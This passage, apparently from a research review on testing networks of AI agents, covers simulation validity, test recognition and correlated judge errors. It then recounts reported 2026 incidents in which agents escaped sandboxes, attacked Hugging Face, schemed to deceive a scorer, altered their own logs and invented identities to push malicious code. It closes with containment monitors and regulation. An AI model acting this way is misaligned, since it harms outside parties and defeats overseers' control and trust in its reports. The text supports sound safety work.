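When simulated people act as a group, their lack of variety can matter as much as their politeness. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulations and found that most compared only averages with real data. When researchers also compared the spread, simulated people usually varied less than real ones. If most of firm A's simulated diners want a table at half past seven, the simulation will show a shortage of tables that real diners would partly avoid by eating at different times.

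The best remedy is to include some real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. Their participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently from them too. The problem is smaller for rival agents, because a tester who can obtain the real agent can put it into the simulation.

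Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor for the differences that remain. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the firm chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 6%. If no runs fail, the factor should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate, since three times zero is zero. With the same factor of 3, the firm would plan for 42% after 20 clean runs and 3% after 300. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and no factor can account for failures that cannot occur in the simulation.

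### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave better in a simulation because they can tell they are in one. In 2025, researchers found that leading models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study of models whose weights anyone can download, in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

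Agents can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried to separate test questions from real users' messages by applying a simple classifier to the internal activity of six open-weight models. At the best point in each network, the classifier could tell a random test question from a random user message more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show recognition.

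A score of 0.7 is well short of certainty, and the classifier may partly have detected differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary messages. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, the models more often mentioned being tested, which suggests that the signal is related to tests. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

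An agent that suspects it is in a simulation can tell the others. Suppose each of the 60 booking agents has a 2% chance of announcing during a run that the market looks simulated. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The whole group may then change its behaviour, which also raises the within-run correlation.

Firm A can search the messages for such remarks and compare runs with and without them. A difference would be a warning but not proof, because strange events in a run could cause both the remarks and the failures. A better experiment varies the clues, for example by replacing invented restaurant names and round prices with recorded ones in half the runs. If agents behave worse in the more realistic half, the ordinary simulation probably made them look better than they are. If there is no difference, the agents may have ignored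 the clues or recognised the test in both halves, so the firm still needs to observe them in real use.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Testers often use model judges to read the logs, and several judges to guard against the errors of one. The number of judges can mislead in the same way as the number of agents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the decisions of ten judges with trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The design-effect formula then gives

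10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges.

The more accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each about 91–93% accurate on a general set of examples, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set about the safety of answers, their average accuracy was 71%, and a majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%.

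Counting every judge's vote as independent can change a study's conclusion. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system appeared significantly better than another when they counted votes this way, but not when they counted each example once. Adding weaker judges from other developers made the panel's errors more independent, but on the general set, a vote among the three strongest models was still more accurate than the mixed panel's.

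Judges can also make the same errors as the agents they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges gave inflated scores to weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. In the booking market, a judge might approve of an agent that books two tables to be safe if the judge would have done the same.

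A set of cases that people have labelled makes it possible to correct for some of these errors. Suppose the judge detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If 2% of the agents fail, it flags

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of them, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false. A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards from 6.7% to the true 2%. Both rates may change with the material, so Reid and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with people whenever the task, the connections between agents, the agents' model or the judge changes.

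### Attackers that stop attacking

A group may also pass a test because the simulated attackers were not really trying. One experiment tested how well three forms of democracy would withstand sabotage: direct votes, elected representatives, and a system in which agents could delegate their votes to others. Ten agents spent 30 rounds choosing how to invest shared resources. The share of agents instructed to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable ranged from zero to 90%.

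The group's decisions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the agents, but this doesn't show that the voting systems were robust, because the saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions. If five of the ten agents are saboteurs but each votes harmfully only a fifth of the time, the group faces an average of one harmful vote per round instead of five.

The tester should therefore measure the attack as well as the defence by counting how often each attacker took an action that served its goal. Firm A could also add a simple program that attacks less inventively than a language model but never stops, such as one that holds four tables every day and releases them at the last minute. If the market withstands the model but not the program, the model was a weak attacker.

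### Has anyone compared a simulation with the real thing?

No published study appears to have simulated a group of language-model agents, deployed the same group, and compared the two. The closest work compares either simulated or deployed agents with people.

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit, and compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. They chose a model without the usual safety training because ordinary models tend to be too polite for a forum where people insult each other. Such a model might also make simulated attackers try harder, but the test would then use a different model from the one real attackers would use.

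The simulation came close to the real forum in the number of users and new discussions, partly because the researchers had set the population's size and activity using other months from the same forum. Features they had set less directly matched less well, which a tester who checked only the number of users would have missed. Simulated discussions were longer, and the same two users met again less often, perhaps because the agents had no memory of their own. Average hostility was too high, with opening posts much more hostile than real ones and replies less hostile.

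Moltbook, the social network for agents, lets researchers study a live population. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that activity there follows many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, but it did not simulate the site. *Form Without Function* (2026) contrasts Moltbook with earlier simulations in general terms. The simulated agents had goals, memories and social surroundings that encouraged them to interact, whereas the Moltbook agents had minimal instructions and no lasting memory. Differences in behavior could therefore come from the agents' design as much as from the difference between simulation and reality.

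Firm A could make the missing comparison itself. Before its first live trial with five agents, it would write down what the simulation predicts for that trial, such as the share of diners served and the number of double bookings, and then compare the predictions with the results. Agreement would support the simulation only for small numbers of agents, but a clear mismatch would be a good reason to fix it before relying on its results for 100 agents.

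### What a report must state

Outsiders can check a simulation only if its report includes more than the average score. For firm A, the essential entries might look like this, with invented results:

| What to state | Firm A's entry |
|---|---|
| Independent runs and agents per run | 300 runs of 60 agents, each with its own starting history |
| Failures per run, with a margin | 2 of 300 runs, or 0.7% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.4%) |
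| Discarded runs | 11 further runs stopped because of a server fault |
| Exact models, instructions, tools and settings | In the attached files, with the date of every run |
| Comparison | 300 runs from the same starting histories in which agents could not exchange messages |
| Check of the simulated diners | 40 people repeated 60 bookings; success was 9 points lower |
| Check of the judge | Compared with 200 cases that people had labelled; found 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of successes |
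| Signs that agents recognised the test | Remarks in 14 runs, none of which failed |
| Strength of the attackers | Took a harmful action on 71% of days |

The exact model version is easy to overlook. In one part of their study, Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of DeepSeek agents, one that had talked and one that had not. The groups ran under different model names, and nobody recorded the precise versions, so a change of model could explain part of the difference between them.

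Instructions and random seeds may not be enough to reproduce a run either. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* notes that a model can produce different text from the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely next word, because its output depends on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. In a group of agents, one changed word can alter everything that follows. Firm A should therefore publish the complete logs, with private details removed, so others can count the failures again and apply a different judge to the same events.

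## What happens when agents under test reach each other or the outside world?

The error margins in firm A's report assume that runs can't affect each other. Testers tend to take this for granted because each run has its own sandbox. But they usually start many runs at once, and the sandboxes often share something, such as the service from which agents install software. If one agent can leave information there that another can read, the agents under test form a network that nobody designed.

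In 2026, agents under test reached each other or the outside world at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In both cases, the agents also acted against real people or companies outside the test.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

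The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products to find out the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that its products use, and no second model reviewed their risky actions.

Agents in training had been leaving each other messages on this service since May. The first message asked for a file that the agent needed for its task but couldn't reach. OpenAI's technical report shows several points at which staff could have stepped in:

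| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could go on |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
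| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | – |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | – |
| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the research model.

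According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that let them get the right flag for any task in the benchmark without solving it. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but could teach the others something.

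The agents that attacked Hugging Face downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool.

Broken tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for getting answers in ways that OpenAI did not intend. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

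The incident is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would attack outside systems. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100.

The outside investigation did not cover the earlier events in training or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

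### Fake identities in AISI's test

AISI's test compared two simulated computer networks, which seven models tried to break into over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The model developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test.

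In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

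One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The agents could reach each other without breaking out of anything because they all had access to the public internet.

The behaviour began on July 25, three days before AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

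It was also unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was simulated would not explain those cases. The researchers found similar but less prominent results for other companies' models.

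### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems four times while Anthropic was testing them in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The usual cyber safeguards were off during these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet.

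Anthropic missed one of the four incidents when it first searched its records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious. According to Anthropic, Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, much as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described milder cases, some of which happened while its staff were using Claude. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits on its web-fetching tool. The last two kinds of action bypassed active restrictions.

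Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, so outsiders can't easily check that claim. None of the four kinds of action depends on a second agent, so a tester could look for all of them with one agent and a set of imitation websites.

### What happens to the scores

When agents share solutions, a test can greatly overstate what one agent can do. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 5% of attempts, and a tester makes 20 attempts in parallel. With isolated agents, the expected score is 5%. Now suppose the first agent to succeed posts its solution where the others find it. All 20 then succeed whenever at least one does, and the chance of that is

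1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The expected score rises from 5% to 64%, although no agent has become better at the task. The higher figure is a fair estimate of what 20 cooperating copies can do, which may be worth knowing, but it overstates one agent's ability. The 20 attempts also succeed or fail together, so they count as a single observation.

Contact between agents can lower scores as well as raise them. OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on the scorer instead of their tasks, and some wrecked their own runs to benefit the others. A tester therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. It is safer to discard the affected runs and repeat them in isolation.

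Safety results have the same problem. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of all those launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Neither figure measures how often an isolated agent would attack a company. The agents shared one message board, so their actions were not independent, and the incident is closer to one failure than to 700.

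Agents went beyond AISI's test in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). But some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. If three of the nine runs went beyond the test only for that reason, the count falls to 6 of 43 without them and p rises to about 0.12.

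It is harder to establish how much the agents influenced each other. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some justified joining by saying that their peers were already doing it. However, Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade.

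To separate the two explanations, a tester could give the same unsolvable tasks to three randomly chosen groups of isolated agents. The first group would find no messages, the second would find stored messages about harmless matters, and the third would find stored messages about an attack. If the first group attacked as often as the third, peer influence would explain little.

Testing a single agent would reveal part of the fault. A tester can give one agent an impossible task and watch whether it starts probing its sandbox. But such a test would not have shown what the group could achieve. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

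The agents also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, at least one recorded command differs from the one the computer ran. The investigators found only small trials of this but couldn't rule out subtler cases. A model judge that relies on such a record can pass an agent that cheated, so testers need a second record that the agents can't access.

### Pauses, barriers and monitors

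OpenAI's first pause, in early July, lasted about two days. Staff treated the incident as a security breach in one piece of software and repaired that software. The unsolvable tasks and the persistent model remained, and agents had a new message board the day after testing resumed. The second pause went much further. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

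OpenAI then rebuilt the barriers around its research systems. It no longer allows high-risk tests any direct or indirect route to the live internet, and they can get web material only from a stored copy. Two separate layers of network controls surround each test, so that a single unknown weakness should not be enough for an agent to get out. The company is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly, because a series of small, unrelated changes can open a gap that a one-time check would miss.

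Another model now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its detection of such behaviour after learning what had happened. And in June, staff investigated an alert but let the test continue.

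AISI staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute now requires a reason for giving a test internet access, watches tests as they run, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. In a later post, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that blocks an escape attempt before the agent can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

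Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that the software's makers didn't know about, and nobody can list the remaining ones in advance.

### What a closed test leaves out

Agents such as Dots work on the live web, where pages change and strangers reply. A closed test loses some of that realism. AISI accepted the risk of open access to keep it, and admits that it did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved.

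Isolating a test can also make its tasks impossible. The first message at OpenAI came from an agent that couldn't access a file it needed. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to break through the barriers because its task referred to documents on the internet, which it was not allowed to use. A tester who cuts off the internet should confirm that every task can still be solved without it. Letting agents report that a task is impossible, and giving them full marks when they are right, would also help.

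Closed tests may lose less realism than they seem to. Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5 attack in simulated copies of AISI's test, so a closed test could have revealed this behaviour without involving a real maintainer. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that its targets are simulated. Good behaviour in a closed test is weaker evidence, since the agent may behave well only because it recognises the test.

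To learn the most that a model can do, a tester has to switch the safeguards off, and the test should then be completely isolated. To learn how a product will behave, the tester can leave the production safeguards on and use simulated services, like the copies of Gmail and PayPal in DTap. Questions that these tests can't answer are left for a small live trial, with low spending limits and a person who can stop it.

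A test of a network should have a barrier around the whole group of agents. Agents within a run should be able to communicate through a channel the tester records, but agents in different runs should share nothing they can write to. The tester can check that runs are separate by putting a different harmless phrase into each one and searching the other runs' logs for it. If the phrase from run 12 turns up in run 40, the two runs were in contact, and the tester can no longer count them as independent observations. This check will miss agents that pass on an idea in their own words, so the tester should also repeat some runs one at a time, resetting everything in between, and compare the scores with those from the original runs.

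## Who can test a network that no single organisation controls, and what do the rules require?

A tester can put a barrier around a group of agents only if all of them are available for the test. OpenAI and AISI ran every agent in their own tests. A firm whose agents deal with other firms' agents usually controls only its own agents.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In an *open environment*, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure, and nobody sets rules for all of them.

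| | One organisation governs | Several share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can assemble the agents for a test | That organisation | The participants together, or the platform's operator | Nobody |
| Who can see the records | That organisation | Each participant sees its own, unless a shared log joins them | Each organisation sees its own |
| Who can act on a bad result | That organisation | Participants for their own agents, the platform for what passes between them | Each organisation, for its own agents only |

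A firm can misjudge its own level because it leaves the first level as soon as a customer sends an agent to its service desk, even if the firm itself has changed nothing.

### One organisation runs everything

The Australian telecoms company Telstra has tried out a network that repairs itself. When part of it fails without warning, agents detect the outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. When one company controls all the agents, it can run copies of them on an imitation network, break something on purpose, read every message and switch everything off.

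Records don't always reveal the cause of a failure. According to Reid and colleagues, the record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. Better record-keeping helps with both problems. In other cases there is no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm, and then only the group as a whole can be held responsible.

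Monitoring can also miss a pattern spread across many agents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other Claude agents. Anderson writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed against this, and that all the monitoring methods he knows of check agents one at a time. If the hackers had divided the tasks between two companies' models, neither company would have had the complete record.

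Someone in the organisation must also approve the system. Conventional risk assessment starts from a list of everything the system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many such systems never get past the experimental phase for this reason. They suggest that assessors could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or let the agent build up a track record as an apprentice does. Unlike an apprentice, an agent can't be held accountable for its mistakes.

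### Several organisations share a marketplace

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose agent negotiates with suppliers' agents to buy server hardware. The company lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then notices during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the purchase on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

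The company could have found this fault on its own by changing the limit halfway through a practice negotiation. But it can only build stand-ins for the suppliers' agents, so it can't find out alone how the real ones behave.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared rules require every participant to enter its agents in joint tests, in a sandbox that resembles the real marketplace. Suppliers may object that rivals would learn how their agents bargain. A neutral operator could reduce this risk by running the agents without revealing their instructions, though rivals might still learn something from the results. A participant might also submit an agent that behaves better in the sandbox than in the market, so the operator should compare the agent's behaviour in both.

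To trace a failure from one company to another, investigators need records they can match up. Each agent needs an identity that can be traced to a responsible organisation, and the network needs a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each participant also signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature shows who vouched for the record, but doesn't prove that the action happened.

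The harder problem is finding someone with a reason to look for faults. When sellers' agents collude on prices, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues conclude that the marketplace must make monitoring compulsory, watch for matching price movements and suspend the agents involved. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also earn more when prices rise. Customers would then need a competition authority or another outsider with access to the records to look for collusion.

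The marketplace can delay transactions, limit how often agents act, or exclude an agent. It can't fix a supplier's agent, so a joint test is useful only if the supplier acts on the findings or the marketplace is willing to exclude the agent.

### Nobody is in charge

On the open web, agents at many firms may rely on the same public server for tools such as a translation service or a market data feed. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter one of these tools so it still returns the right data but adds hidden instructions. Agents that obey or repeat the instructions could spread them within hours to dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another.

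Each organisation can test whether its own agent obeys a doctored tool, but none can gather all the agents that use the server for a test. The server's maintainers can withdraw the tool, but they may not know who has used it, and they can't remove the instructions from other firms' agents. Other agents also increasingly write the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by AISI in which the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

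Firms can volunteer for common standards and joint tests, but if only some agents are tested, many encounters will involve an untested one. If 60% of agents have passed a joint test and agents meet at random, both sides have passed in only 0.6² = 36% of encounters. Firms can raise this share by letting their agents deal only with others that have passed, provided the agents can check whether another agent has passed. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the proofs.

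Without such proofs, it is hard to know how many independent parties a network contains. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. One owner could have dozens of agents vouch for each other, as Microsoft's red-teamers did with three accounts.

Some services govern what agents do in a small part of the open web. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, letting some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things. The shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. They could use these records to notice a surge of agent purchases that no single shop would recognise as unusual. However, the records don't include what the agents said to each other.

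No single operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues point out that operators have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one and caused disruption.

### What developers publish

In August 2026 Anderson found that system cards included almost no tests of several agents together. The card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities, and the only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between simulated sellers. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5 card lists "multi-agent orchestration", in which one agent directs others, alongside software engineering and long-context work. Such a test measures how much a team of agents can get done, not whether the team is safe.

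In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It said the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

Later that month, Anthropic published the card for Opus 5.5, which reports how the model behaves as an agent in a coding tool and when operating a computer. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This matters to a firm building a team of agents, because one agent may pass a malicious request to another. But the firm can't work out from the refusal rate alone how often such a request would get through the whole team.

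The November system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 may go further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives one part of it the heading "The Anti-Swarm". That part is in the alignment chapter, between honesty and AISI's testing, which suggests that Anthropic now treats group behaviour as a safety matter as well as a capability. Anthropic published its more detailed experiments on groups, such as the 45 agents that searched for security flaws on a shared forum, separately from its system cards.

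A developer can test its own model alongside a rival's without the rival's permission, because most leading models are for sale. Vending-Bench Arena already mixes models from several companies. But a tester can't buy another firm's finished agent, with its private instructions and the memories it has built up in use.

### What the laws attach to

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A company that provides a general-purpose model must evaluate it and reduce any systemic risks if the model is powerful enough, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Other duties, which take effect later, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, for example in recruitment or credit scoring.

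Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

Zara, the agent that interviews job applicants, would probably count as high-risk if a firm used it in the EU. If applicants began sending agents to their interviews, Zara's provider would have to consider the effects, but it would have no right under Article 72 to obtain those agents for a test. Restaurant bookings are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles would not apply to the booking market even if its agents behaved badly.

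The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and explains how developers can meet their duties. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them. It also asks developers to monitor their models after release, which Goemans and colleagues see as part of a move beyond pre-release checks. The code covers interaction between AI systems, but as a property of one developer's model. A developer can study much of this interaction with copies of its own model.

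California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters for networks because the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem ran inside OpenAI.

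SB 53 doesn't address networks of agents separately. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which a frontier model plays one of several listed roles. A devastating cyberattack by a group of agents could meet that definition. Thousands of small losses in a market where prices had drifted upwards would be much harder to fit under it. A company that runs a marketplace for agents but trains no frontier model has no duties under this law.

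New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this requirement as the first in any US state. All three states' laws put the main duties on the developer. An auditor of one developer may learn how it tests groups of its own agents, but would see little of what those agents encounter at a customer's firm.

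Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether or not they trained the model. It recommends testing agents together as well as individually, to find problems that arise when they interact. This advice comes closest to the argument for system-level evaluation, but it is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it fully only for agents it controls.

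| Rules | Who has the main duties | How they cover interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Resilience, and analysis after release where relevant |
| EU code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model, if it signs | Collusion and conflict as possible sources of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Only if a model contributes to catastrophic harm |
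| Singapore's framework | Organisation that deploys agents (voluntary) | Advice to test agents together |

### Adapt the rules for models, or add others?

The best argument for keeping rules at the level of the model, as for testing there, is that a few developers can keep a fault out of every agent built on their models. Goemans and colleagues think such rules can partly adapt to what people build on models. A developer can ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the most the model could ever do. For a network, the developer might test what 50 copies with a shared forum and $10,000 worth of computing can do in a week.

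Goemans and colleagues also suggest that developers work with outside testers and with national security agencies that have restricted data. They suggest that developers forecast how much a released model could still improve through better software. They consider forecasts most promising for the effect of extra computing power, which follows fairly regular trends. The effects of widely using many agents are much harder to forecast, since researchers have difficulty measuring how large those effects are even now.

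For what remains, they propose rules at other points:

- *Systems.* A company whose software makes a model much more capable would test the result and take some of the responsibility. Identifying these companies among the many that build on models would be difficult.
- *Organisations.* Developers and deployers would need internal review, clear accountability and perhaps a licence. This can turn into box-ticking, a licence may favour established companies, and the approach works poorly for models that anyone can download.
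- *Agents.* Rules would limit what an agent may access, give it a traceable identity and set standards for how it communicates with others.
- *Cloud providers.* Companies that rent out computing power would check who their customers are and watch for signs of misuse. A sudden rise in computing together with an automated warning about content could justify looking at a few logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is affordable or compatible with privacy law.

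Critics could say these rules are premature and would create a costly patchwork. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the proposals may prove unworkable, but argue that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some of the responsibility moved to companies that build on its models. Goemans and colleagues do say the new rules should complement model-level rules, not replace them.

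The earlier outbreak calculation supports combining measures by developers with measures by the platforms that agents use. Developers can train models to lower p, the chance that an agent accepts a harmful idea, and a rule for models can require them to try. A marketplace or messaging service can limit messages to lower k, the number of agents each one messages, whatever models its users have chosen. In an open environment nobody can limit k for everyone, so more depends on the models and on how each firm protects its own agents.

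Some faults have little to do with the model. If an agent checks its spending limit only once, the fault lies in the software around the model, so better training may not help. Placing a duty on the company that deploys the agent would be more useful. If two sellers' agents drive up prices even though each follows sensible instructions, the marketplace is usually in the best position to notice.

Rules for models, systems and platforms also overlap. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but everyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity and has looser safeguards in those fields. Testing the shared model provides information about both products, but a network that contains Mythos agents could carry out requests that Fable's safeguards would block.

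### How far outside assessors can see

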